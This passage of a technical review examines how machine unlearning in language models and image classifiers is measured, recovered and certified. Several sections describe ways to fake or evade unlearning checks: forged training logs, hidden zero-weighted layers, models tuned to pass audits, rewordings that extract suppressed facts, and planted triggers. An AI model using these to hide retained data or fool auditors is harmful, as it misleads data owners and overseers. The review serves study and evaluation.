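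The experiment has some weaknesses. Ten models give only a rough estimate of a curve. The comparison copies were trained on none of the planted examples, while each unlearned copy had trained on all three sets and unlearned only one, so some of the difference U-LiRA detected may come from the 200 planted examples that were supposed to stay. Comparing with copies trained on those 200 would have ruled this out. A model may also retain an example more strongly after training on it 15 times than after training on it once in pretraining.

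U-LiRA also detects differences in either direction, so a successful attack doesn't mean that anyone could get Jane Doe's salary out of the model. Testing that requires prompting the model for her salary.

### Asking in other words

Gupta and colleagues did this with the two-author forget set. They asked each unlearned model eight rewordings of each of the 40 questions, which gave 320 answers per method. A second language model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

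| Method | Forget quality, two authors | Answers counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

By this measure, unlearning prevented few leaks, even when forget quality was nearly perfect. Different methods tended to leak on different questions, and the leak rate ranged from 45 to 95 percent depending on the method and the form of the question. Microsoft Research's summary of the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

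The exact percentages are less reliable. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In one of the three disagreements, the judge missed a real leak, scoring it 0.19. In the other two, it counted a wrong answer as a leak. One model gave an author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, and the judge gave this 0.739. It seems to have scored the answer highly for having the right sentence structure, which is consistent with the 0.924 correlation between its scores and ROUGE-L.

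This kind of error probably narrows the gap between the methods and the model without unlearning. That model gets most answers right, so the judge has fewer wrong ones to miscount. The leak test also had no reference model that was never trained on the authors. Such a model would have "leaked" some answers too, because some of the questions are easy to guess, such as whether an author is male or whether a man named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait. Without its score, we can't tell how far 72.8 percent is from complete forgetting.

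Some of the answers, however, can't be guesses. The model unlearned with NPO repeated, word for word, a long sentence from the forget set about how one author's writing drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's training in sociology. The AltPO model reproduced the full answer about another author's literary prize. Both methods had a forget quality of 0.919, so a model can score high on this measure and still contain and reproduce some of the exact text.

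The same questions in seven other languages produced 33 leaks in 1,116 answers, or 2.95 percent. This isn't comparable to the much higher figure above, because Gupta and colleagues used ROUGE-L here instead of the judge. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, so it can miss a correct answer in another language if the stored answer is in English, which could explain why Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others.

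### Further training and compression

Researchers can also test for remaining knowledge by changing the weights slightly and seeing whether the answers come back. Łucki and colleagues (2024) tested a model that had used RMU to unlearn hazardous biology. Its accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions was 29.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. After further training on five examples from the retain set, accuracy rose to 62.4 percent, almost the 64.4 percent of the original model. RMU had evidently left most of what the model needed to pick the right options.

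Compression can have a similar effect. Developers often store a model's weights with less precision to make it smaller and faster, a process called quantization. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, and Cho and colleagues both cite work in which quantization restored unlearned knowledge. Rounding could explain this. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.431 to 0.434 and quantization rounds it to two decimal places, both values become 0.43 and the change is lost. Methods that protect utility by changing the weights as little as possible would be the most vulnerable. A company that quantizes a model for release could unintentionally undo its own unlearning.

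### Tests that teach the answers

If a test gives the model the answer, recovering that answer is not evidence that the model still had the knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests do this.

Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model was older than TOFU, so it could not have known the authors, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues treat those questions as being about different people, which is true only if they divided the data by author. If they did, the model must have picked up patterns that run through the whole dataset, perhaps in how GPT-4 phrases a correct option. In that case, a model that had completely forgotten some authors would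 also seem to remember them after further training on the others.

They make a similar argument about prompts. Łucki and colleagues had used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55 percent on almost 1,300 questions. Specifying that many correct answers takes about

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

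100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The string is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers itself. To show that a string can add information, Feng and colleagues trained a model on the test questions until it overfitted them, then used that model and seven questions to search for a string. The same string raised the score of the original model, which had not had this training, from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

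The bit count shows only what is possible. Łucki and colleagues fitted their string to fewer than ten questions, so the search could not directly use the answers to the others. A more likely explanation is that such strings make a model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Another result from Feng and colleagues supports this. With such a string, an unlearned model chose the right letter 53.9 percent of the time but wrote out the right answer only 26.3 percent of the time.

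Further training gave the same pattern. It restored the unlearned models' accuracy when the researchers scored the letter a model found most probable, but not when they scored the answer text it found most probable, especially after NPO. In another test, NPO appeared to remove knowledge with one answer format and to make it easier to extract with another.

These objections weaken some of the evidence more than the rest. Five retained examples are too few to teach a model the answers to almost 1,300 biology questions, so the recovery that Łucki and colleagues saw must have drawn on knowledge already in the model. They measured that recovery with multiple-choice questions, however, so it may overstate how well the model could explain the same facts in its own words. Quantization cannot teach a model anything about the forget set. The sentences that Gupta and colleagues' models recited are too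 long and specific to have come from the questions.

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and report how much information a test adds, and that they check several answer formats. They also suggest treating memorized text as firm evidence that unlearning has failed, but drawing no conclusion from its absence. In experiments like TOFU, giving the reference model the same further training or prompts, and counting only what the unlearned model recovers beyond what the reference model does, would answer much of their criticism.

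### An example, an answer or a fact

No such control exists for knowledge from pretraining, and Chen and colleagues found that this kind of knowledge remained the most after unlearning. They used several methods to elicit answers from models that had unlearned invented authors, real public figures or the Harry Potter books. The scores below measure how much the models' answers overlap with the right answers.

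The audit recovered little on TOFU. NPO had cut the score for ten authors from 0.732 to 0.264, and no audit method raised it above 0.304. For a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, unlearning cut the score from 0.973 to 0.568, but the audit raised it to 0.779. A Llama model scored 0.794 on questions about famous people before unlearning and 0.868 after NPO was used to unlearn ten of them, so this measure showed no forgetting.

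Chen and colleagues suggest that TOFU is easier because the unlearning method receives the exact text the model trained on. For the famous people, it receives biographies, while the pretraining documents from which the model learned about them remain unidentified. Whether this counts as failure depends on which of three goals unlearning was meant to achieve.

One aim of unlearning is to remove an example's influence. Suppose the forget set contains one newspaper article that gives the date of a minister's resignation, and forty articles in the retain set give the same date. A model retrained without that article would still give the date, so a successfully unlearned model should too. It should lose only what it learned from that article alone, such as the article's wording.

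The second is to suppress an answer by training the model to refuse or to say something else when asked for the date. The information may stay in the weights. In the audit, training the Llama model to refuse questions about thirty famous people lowered its score to 0.456, but asking differently raised it to 0.805, slightly above its score before the training. The Harry Potter model denied that any character was the headmaster of Hogwarts, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it replied that he was the headmaster of Hogwarts.

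The third is to remove the fact itself, which means removing the influence of all forty-one articles and anything else from which the date could be worked out. Retraining without the one article doesn't do this, and the developer may have no list of the others.

In the survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether their designers meant to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. They put gradient ascent and NPO in the first group and RMU and refusal training in the second. They also note growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it. In their view, suppression may be enough for filtering harmful content, but data protection law may require removal.

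Suppressing an answer can even move a model further from the retrained one. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* that if a retrained model would give a set of answers with probability ρ, and suppression holds that probability to at most a smaller value α, the two models' output distributions differ by at least ρ − α. In the newspaper example, suppose a retrained model would give the right date with probability 0.6 and suppression cuts this to 0.05. The difference is then at least 0.55, so the best possible observer, shown one answer that is equally likely to come from either model, could identify its source at least 77.5 percent of the time. Suppressing only the exact wording avoids this problem, but the model can still paraphrase the answer.

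Cong and colleagues' own method, EASE, estimates how much the forget set contributes to each possible next token and subtracts that amount as the model runs. It then uses a second estimate to add back the support that comes from similar retained text. EASE had the best overall score in five of the six main TOFU settings. But it corrects the original model's output and leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not satisfy someone who wants their data removed from the weights.

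The difference between removing an example and removing a fact matters less for the people TOFU was designed to represent. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, and they doubt that forgetting a former president even makes sense. If one article is the only source for a fact, removing the article's influence also removes the fact. If the model can still recite the article, unlearning has removed neither.

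## Is retraining the right standard, and can removal be checked without it?

Most tests of unlearning compare the result with a retrained model. Some researchers argue that a match proves less than it seems to, or that popular methods can't achieve one. The comparison is also impractical for a large language model or a single deletion request, because nobody has a retrained model to compare with.

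### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that closeness to a retrained model is no evidence of which data went into a model. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each training step computes a gradient for every example in a batch and moves the weights by the average.
2. Different batches can have the same average. In a network with one weight, a batch with gradients of 1, 3 and 5 moves the weight exactly as far as a batch with gradients of 2, 3 and 4.
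3. Someone who wants to hide the use of an example can go through the training log, find every batch that contains it, and look for a batch of other examples that gives nearly the same update.
4. With those batches swapped in, the log describes a training run that never used the example but ends in the same weights.

Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. If it works, the original model already counts as one that never used the example, so a company could claim to have unlearned the example without changing the model.

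They tested forging on a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. For each update that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the batch that produced the closest weights. With 1,000 images per batch, the weights came within about 0.000001 of those in the log. Large batches make forging easier because the averages of large random samples differ little from one another.

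That distance is less impressive than it looks. The network's learning rate was 0.01, so an image with a gradient of length 1, in a batch of 1,000, moves the weights by 0.00001. The forging error is a tenth of that, and it could be as large as the whole contribution of an image that the network already fits well. The forged log also doesn't record an actual training run. Each step starts from the logged weights, so errors don't build up from one step to the next.

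The stronger reply is that the formal definition of unlearning compares distributions over many training runs, not single models. A six can come from a fair die or a loaded one, but a hundred rolls will usually show which die it is. Similarly, training may be able to reach the same weights with or without an example, but be much more likely to reach them with it.

Thudi and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argued that someone who can forge every possible log can also choose how often to draw each replacement batch, and so make training without the example produce the same distribution of models as training with it. But ordinary training draws its batches at random, so this changes the training procedure, which the formal definition holds fixed. These frequencies also have to be worked out from runs that included the example, so the supposed retraining still depends on it.

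The two sides therefore hold similar positions. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a definition of unlearning must constrain the training process, and that an auditor must check that process as well as the weights. By their argument, inspecting one finished model or one log cannot settle whether data was unlearned. The argument does not undermine measures such as KLoM, which compare many models produced by a fixed procedure.

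### The same data in a different order

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, raise a different problem. They define *retrain equivalence* as a small average distance between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models on m test inputs:

(1/m) Σ ‖prediction of unlearned model − prediction of retrained model‖² ≤ ε

They then ask whether a *local* method, which uses only gradients on the forget set, can reach it when training had several stages. Gradient ascent and NPO are local methods. Language models are usually trained in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training.

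A model with one weight shows the difficulty. Suppose training on dataset A moves the weight halfway from its current value to 1, and training on dataset B moves it halfway to 0. Starting at 0, training on A and then B gives 0.5 and then 0.25. Training on B and then A gives 0 and then 0.5. Retraining without A gives 0 in both cases.

Now let gradient ascent unlearn A, with a step size that increases the weight's distance from 1 by a tenth at every step. The model that learned A first reaches the retrained value of 0 after about three steps, and the model that learned A last needs about seven. No single number of steps suits both, and a method that sees only the current weights and dataset A has no way of knowing which history it is dealing with. (In this tiny example the weight itself would give the history away. In a large network, nobody knows how to read it off.)

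Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and gradient ascent then unlearns the same forget set from each. After enough steps, the distance between their predictions is at least

C(1 + ρ)^(2t)

where t is the number of steps, and C and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data, the step size and the initial difference between the models. Since the distance grows exponentially, the two models can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

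The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent on a squared loss eventually moves past any fixed target, whatever the training history, so failure after many steps is expected. The theorem doesn't establish how close a model might come to the target in the first few steps. It also compares both histories with a single retrained model, although the natural comparison for each would be a model retrained in its original order. It doesn't cover methods that use retained data, training designed to make later unlearning easier, or certified methods, so it excludes fine-tuning, NegGrad+, SCRUB and most of the 2023 competition entries.

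The experiments cover the first few steps. Yu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last in the training order, then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO.

The order made a large difference. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals had come first, but by only 2.9 when they had come last. According to the published scores, refusals were forgotten most slowly when they had been learned last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The effect on mathematics accuracy also varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders in some models.

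The training order also affected what the model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model on two wordings of an unsafe answer and one refusal, in each of the six possible orders, then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. In four of the orders only that wording became unlikely, while in the other two both unsafe wordings did.

These experiments show that a model's history affects the outcome of local unlearning. Yu and colleagues did not measure how far each model ended up from its own retrained counterpart. A developer who knows the training order, as most do for their own models, could tune the method to it.

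### Other reference distributions

Retraining isn't the only possible reference. Georgiev and colleagues point out that any useful distribution of models would serve, as long as it is independent of the forget set. A model drawn from such a distribution can't reveal what the forget set contains, and neither can an unlearned model that is indistinguishable from one. The distribution has to be useful as well as independent, because a network that gives every image the same label is also independent of the forget set.

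One use is to stop KLoM from penalizing a repair step that makes a network slightly more confident about every image. The tester could retrain without the forget set, apply the same repair step, and use the result as the reference. Both groups of models would then have the extra confidence, so KLoM would measure only differences due to the forget set.

For a language model, a developer might use a copy saved before the forget set entered training. This requires no retraining, but the copy also lacks everything the model learned later. The forged training of Thudi and colleagues doesn't qualify, because its batch frequencies depend on the example it is supposed to leave out.

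The tester has to choose the reference before seeing the results. Otherwise, with enough references to pick from, the tester could make almost any method look close to one of them.

### Scoring without retraining

A developer who handles requests as they arrive needs a check that takes much less computation than retraining. The 2025 version of *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* proposes a score for each example, called IAM (interpolated approximate measurement). IAM starts from two responses to the example, one from the original model, which has fitted it, and one from a shadow model that never trained on it and can only generalize from others. It fills in a series of levels between these responses and estimates where the unlearned model's response falls. A score of 1 means the example is fully retained, and 0 means it is completely unlearned.

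The shadow model takes the place of the retrained model here, but the developer can train it in advance and reuse it for many requests. IAM can work with just one shadow model. When exact unlearning removed 500 CIFAR-100 images at a time, IAM distinguished removed images from retained ones better than several membership attacks that were also limited to one shadow model.

One weakness of the score is that an example would look completely unlearned even if it had badly overshot its target. The score averages, over the levels, the probability that a response at that level would be lower than the unlearned model's. If unlearning pushes the response far below every level, all these probabilities are close to zero, and so is the score.

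The 2024 version of *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* used its own score to monitor approximate methods over a series of requests and found two problems that a single test would miss. Unlearning new data could disturb the results of earlier deletions, and almost all the methods unlearned some groups of data less completely than others.

#### A statistical audit of the whole forget set

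Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, do without shadow models altogether. Their audit, statistical membership inference, collects the features that the unlearned network computes for three groups of images: retained, unseen and forgotten. It treats the forgotten group as a mixture,

forgotten ≈ (1 − ρ) × retained + ρ × unseen

and estimates ρ, the share that looks unseen. If a feature averages 4 on retained images, 2 on unseen ones and 2.5 on forgotten ones, ρ is 0.75. The actual audit matches more than averages. One version also uses the way features vary together, and a more accurate one, SMI-M, uses the similarity between pairs of images.

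SMI-M takes about four seconds once the features are available, compared with 41 minutes to train one shadow model on the same task. Its estimates become stable with about 200 forgotten images, so the audit is not much use for one person's few photographs.

Sun and colleagues tested it on image classifiers after removing a random 5 or 10 percent of the training data. SMI-M gave retraining scores between 90 and 94 percent, SCRUB between 62 and 78, fine-tuning between 55 and 69, and Fisher forgetting between 33 and 45. The ranking is plausible, and the gap between retraining and the heuristic methods is large.

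The absolute scores are harder to trust. A retrained model should score 100 percent, but if it would score only 92 on a particular dataset, a tester without one wouldn't know that 92 is the best score to expect. Sun and colleagues mainly judge audits by how close they bring retrained models to 100, but an audit that gave every model 100 would also get a perfect result on that measure. The mixture is also an odd assumption for this paper, which argues that forgotten images occupy a different region of feature space from unseen ones. A forgotten feature averaging 1 in the example above would lie outside the range from 2 to 4, and no mixture could describe it. Finally, ρ describes the whole forget set, so a few images that the network still remembers perfectly could go unnoticed.

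### A test that the retrained model fails

A good way to check an unlearning test is to see whether a retrained model passes it. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, did this for language models, using invented facts so they could control exactly what each model had learned.

Yang and Yeung took nine small language models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion weights, and ran each with five random seeds, for 45 combinations. Each model learned four facts to forget and four to retain, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text. The retrained model was trained on the same text without the facts to forget. Because the models learned both kinds of fact together, going back to the starting model would not solve the task, since it would lose the retained facts too. They then produced 820 unlearned models with several methods, including gradient ascent and NPO.

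#### The usual comparison rewards remaining knowledge

Researchers often score such models by comparing their outputs with the retrained model's on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung checked this score by rewording the forgotten facts. They measured the loss in nats, where a loss 1 nat lower means a probability 2.7 times as high.

Models with an adequate result on the usual score had a loss on the reworded facts 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never been trained on. This corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high, so the models still contained much of the information that unlearning was supposed to remove. They matched the retrained model only on the wordings used in the score.

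Gradient ascent, NPO and a third method that trains on particular wordings mostly suppressed those wordings, and 77 to 87 percent of the resulting models still showed knowledge of the facts. Methods that edit the weights more directly, for instance by subtracting the change caused by learning the facts, made models forget the facts however they were worded, but also damaged their knowledge of facts they were meant to keep.

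#### A screen that works in one direction

Yang and Yeung's alternative needs no retrained model. They measure how much the loss on each reworded fact has changed from the starting model, which had learned none of the facts. They do the same for invented facts that no model has ever learned. If the loss has risen significantly less, or fallen more, on the facts the model was meant to forget than on the never-learned facts, the model retains some of the information and fails the test.

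The screen can reject a model only if it uses enough never-learned facts. With four of them and four forgotten facts, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight into two groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. After the correction for testing up to 20 models at once, that is too large to reject any model, however much forgotten information it retains, and this version rejected none of the 820 models. With 16 never-learned facts, there are 4,845 ways to divide them, and the screen rejected 498.

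The test rejected the original model in all 45 combinations and accepted the retrained model in 44, using wordings held back until the end. But passing is weak evidence of success, because only 28 percent of the models that passed were as close to the never-learned level as repeated retraining runs typically are to one another.

#### Why the retrained model failed

To turn the screen into a complete test, Yang and Yeung first added two fixed requirements. The loss on the retained facts had to be at most 0.5 nats. They also taught the model the forgotten facts again, after which its distance from the original model on other text had to be at most 0.5.

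Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models passed all three parts of the test, and the retrained models passed it in 1 of the 45 combinations.

The thresholds caused the failures. The original model had learned the retained facts and had not unlearned anything, but it met the requirement for those facts in only four combinations, with a median loss of 1.20 on them. It also failed the round trip in 31 combinations, because extra training on facts it had already learned changed its other outputs. Without the retrained models for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that almost every unlearning method fails.

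Yang and Yeung then set the thresholds relative to the retrained model and allowed for the differences between retraining runs. By this standard, 38 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations. Of those 38, 29 came from the Qwen family, which got the largest allowance because its retraining runs differed most. With the smallest allowance applied to every family, only four models passed. This version of the test can't replace retraining, because its thresholds come from the retrained model.

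#### Facts that a model can guess

The screen is also limited without a retrained model because it relies on the assumption that a forgotten fact should be as unfamiliar as one the model never learned. This assumption fails when the retained data make the fact easier to guess.

In TOFU, for example, a model retrained without some of the invented authors has a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, because it learns from the remaining authors what such answers look like. On new questions that no model has trained on, the loss is about 8. The screen therefore requires much more forgetting than retraining would produce, and it rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs.

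Yang and Yeung prove that tests of this kind generally have this problem. Suppose two situations look the same to the tester, but the retained data reveal the fact in only one of them. The right amount of forgetting differs, yet any rule based on what the tester sees must give the same model in both. Under the theorem's assumptions, that model is wrong in at least one of them.

A tester can at least find out which situation applies. Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence into the starting model's prompt and measure how well it then predicts the fact. In a controlled experiment, this estimate correlated at 0.97 with how much the retrained model actually lacked. But the tester has to know which retained text supports the fact, and testers seldom know this for pretraining data.

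The experiments tested only small models and four forgotten facts at a time, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. The failed thresholds are a more general concern because many benchmarks also set fixed targets that nobody has tested on a retrained model.

### What outputs cannot show

Yang and Yeung also built models designed to cheat the test. One is the original model with 10 subtracted from the logits of the forgotten answers, so it keeps all its knowledge. In 12 of the 45 combinations, it passed every part of the revised test that uses only the model's outputs.

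Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no test of outputs can rule out such cases. Take any network g that passes the test, even a retrained one. Let h_g(x) be the activity of its last hidden layer for an input x, and let V and b be the weights and constants that turn this activity into an output. Now place the original network's last hidden layer, h_f(x), beside it and connect it to the output with weights of zero:

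output = V·h_g(x) + 0·h_f(x) + b

The second term is always zero, so the enlarged network gives the same output as g on every input. Any score based on outputs, such as accuracy, U-LiRA or distance to retrained models, is therefore the same for both. But the enlarged network still contains everything the original network had computed about the forgotten data.

The proof applies to any network that can take the extra units, so information could be hidden in a language model in the same way. But it proves only that such networks could exist. Ordinary unlearning methods may not produce them, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested no language models. They also give an exception for cases where the features are fixed and known and only a linear output layer is in question. Enough outputs then determine the layer's weights completely, so no information can be hidden in them.

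How much the hidden information matters depends on who has the weights. Someone who can only send inputs to the enlarged network can learn no more from it than from g, since the outputs are identical, but someone with the weights can read the hidden layer or train the network further. The formal definition of unlearning covers the weights, so the enlarged network would fail it.

#### Looking inside

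Experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that something similar happens with real methods. They used 14 methods to make a small network forget the digit 3. Almost all of them reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6 percent or less, including the trivial method of deleting the output for "3", which leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to recover information from a hidden layer. A probe should still partly succeed after the digit is removed, because a network never trained on 3s still computes features that separate them from other digits. They therefore compared each result with those of five retrained networks. No heuristic method fell within the retrained networks' range on every probe. The gradient methods left the digit too easy to relearn, and methods that delete directions from a layer removed more than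 retraining would.

In a second experiment, 1 percent of CIFAR-10's training images contained planted triggers, and only a tenth of the images with triggers were identified. Editing the last layer or a middle layer of a ResNet-18 cut the success rate of three kinds of trigger from 77–100 percent to 1.5–7.8 percent. After an edit to the last layer, one further training step on 120 clean images and 8 with the trigger restored the success rate to 76–100 percent. In a network that had never learned the trigger, the success rate after the same step was only 1–2 percent, so the eight images alone can't explain the recovery. After an edit to the middle layer, the trigger took five steps to return.

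Probing a network's internals thus catches failures that output tests miss, but it still requires retrained models, because a probe's result means little without the range of results that retrained models give. Probing also can't prove that the data are gone, because it finds only information that the chosen probes can detect.

### Checks by outsiders

A person who has asked a company to delete their data usually can't retrain the model or inspect its layers. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides checks on unlearning into those based on a model's behavior and those based on its parameters. It also warns that the honesty of companies offering unlearning is often in doubt.

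In one check, the data owner adds a trigger to the data before handing them over, later requests deletion, and then tests whether the trigger still works. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) objects that such checks nearly always require changes to the data before training and cover only a small set of examples chosen in advance. People whose unaltered photographs have already been used to train a model therefore cannot use these checks.

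A dishonest company can also fine-tune a model to pass existing checks, as *Really Unlearned?* (2024) shows. The paper proposes a less direct check, in which the data owner asks for some examples to be deleted and then tests the network on a different example, chosen because the network's answer depends on whether the others were in the training data. *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is more pessimistic. It sorts the checks designed to catch dishonest companies into two types and describes unlearning processes that can pass both types while keeping the information.

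Thudi and colleagues suggest checking the computation instead. With *verifiable computing*, a company could prove that it had run a particular procedure on particular data. They add that this would not be enough, because the company could run the procedure on forged batches, so an auditor would also need to control where the data came from. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* points out that a company using heuristic unlearning can also carry out its approximate method faithfully and still leave part of the data's influence in the model.

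## What would a formal guarantee add, and what does it cost?

Tests of unlearning can only give a lower bound on ε. Certified unlearning gives an upper bound by proving that a method satisfies the (ε,δ) definition for a known ε and δ.

Take δ as zero and an attacker who is equally likely to face an unlearned or a retrained model. Suppose the attacker's rule answers "unlearned" for a share a of unlearned models and a share b of retrained ones. The definition requires a ≤ e^ε · b and 1 − b ≤ e^ε(1 − a). The attacker's accuracy, (a + 1 − b)/2, is highest when both sides are equal, and it is then

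e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, the limit on an attack's accuracy is 73.1 percent. At ε = 8 it is 99.97 percent, or about one mistake in 3,000 attempts. Real attacks may be much less accurate, but a certificate with ε = 8 gives no reason to expect that.

### Getting close, then adding noise

Most certified methods first bring the weights to within a known distance Δ of the retrained weights, then add random noise to hide the difference that remains. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, add normally distributed noise to every weight, with standard deviation

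σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ. The unlearned model is compared with a retrained model that has the same noise added, because anyone could tell a noisy network from a clean one.

The total length of the noise grows with the number of weights d, and is about σ√d. That is roughly 300 times Δ for 4,000 weights and 16,000 times Δ for the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18. A large network can therefore stay accurate only if Δ is tiny.

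### Why convex losses are easier

If a loss is strongly convex, it curves upward by at least some amount μ in every direction. The gradient is zero at the retrained solution w_r, so at any other point w

‖w − w_r‖ ≤ ‖∇L_r(w)‖ / μ

If the gradient has length 0.001 and μ is 0.1, the retrained weights are at most 0.01 away. The developer can calculate this bound without finding the retrained weights. Getting closer takes little extra work. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) studies this kind of problem and finds that stricter ε, δ and accuracy targets increase the number of passes through the retained data only logarithmically.

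A deep network's loss has many low points, so a small gradient does not show how far the network is from a retrained model. Proofs then depend on other constants, such as the loss's steepest possible slope. In *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026) note that this constant is typically large and that calculating it for a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known.

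Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, show how much convexity matters. In their method, the developer saves the weights partway through training. When a deletion request arrives, the developer returns to that point, repeats the last K of the T training steps on the retain set alone, and adds noise. Let η be the step size, G the greatest possible length of the gradient, L the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and N_f/N the share of the data to forget. The average distance from the retrained weights is at most

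2ηG(T − K) · N_f/N for a convex loss, and

2G[(1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K] / L · N_f/N for a nonconvex one.

If ηL is 0.01 and the developer repeats half of 1,000 steps, the nonconvex bound is about 4,000 times the convex one. If the developer repeats half of 10,000 steps, it is more than 10^41 times the convex one, because the proof has to allow for a small early difference growing at every step. Real training runs may never move that far apart, but the noise has to be large enough to cover the bound. These bounds also limit only the average distance, so the noise must also be divided by δ, which makes it 100,000 times larger when δ = 0.00001.

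Mu and Klabjan's main comparison on a ResNet-18 leaves out the noise that the guarantee depends on, so it tests only the rewinding. Rewinding lowered performance on the forget set but didn't bring the weights noticeably closer to those of a retrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the network.

### Newton updates in deep networks

Zhang and colleagues start from the Newton update. In a deep network, some curvatures may be zero or negative, so dividing by them can give a wildly wrong result. The researchers add a constant λ to every curvature to make it positive, and they limit the length of the weight vector to C during training. With M as the fastest rate at which the curvature can change and λ_min as the lowest curvature, the remaining error is at most

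2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

A fast approximation of the curvature adds further terms, but makes the whole method more than ten times faster than retraining.

When λ_min is zero or negative, as one expects with a nonconvex loss, the bound can never be smaller than 2C. Any two models whose weight vectors have length C or less are already within 2C of each other, so the original model meets that limit before any update, and the proof does not show that the Newton step brings it closer. On CIFAR-10, C was 20, so 2C was 40. The calculated bound fell from 35,078 without the added constant λ to 43.8 with λ at 10,000, while the measured distance stayed at about 26.

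Zhang and colleagues also could not find the true values of some quantities in the calculation, so they set M and a similar constant to 1 and λ_min to zero. They then chose a noise level that preserved accuracy and calculated the resulting guarantee, an ε between 100 and 5,000 with δ between 0.1 and 1. An ε of 100 allows an attacker to be right practically every time, and at δ = 1 any method satisfies the definition.

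### Clipped, noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid unknown constants by limiting how far each step can move the weights. The main version of their method works as follows:

1. If the original weight vector is longer than C₀, shrink it to that length.
2. Compute the gradient g on a batch of retained data, and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
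3. Update the weights by w ← w − η(g + λw) + noise, where λ now sets the strength of weight decay, a pull toward zero.
4. Repeat the second and third steps T times, then fine-tune on the retain set without clipping or noise.

The proof compares two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original model and the other from a model trained without the forget set. After the first step, the two weight vectors are at most 2C₀ apart. Without weight decay, each update adds at most 2ηC₁ to that distance, whatever the shape of the loss. The noise only has to hide a distance up to this bound. The final fine-tuning can't weaken the guarantee because it never uses the forget set.

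Without weight decay, the method is (ε,δ)-unlearning if the variance of the noise in each step is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T)

With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, η = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best number of steps is 200 and σ is about 29, compared with 194 if all the noise is added at once. Even 29 is far too much noise when the entire weight vector has length at most 20. Weight decay reduces the noise needed by drawing the two runs together, and with a more exact formula Koloskova and colleagues could use a σ of 0.25 in the run they illustrate.

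#### How large were the experiments?

The networks had about 4,000 weights for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10 percent of the data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. In the CIFAR-10 run they illustrate, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then recovered during fine-tuning and overtook retraining within about one pass through the data.

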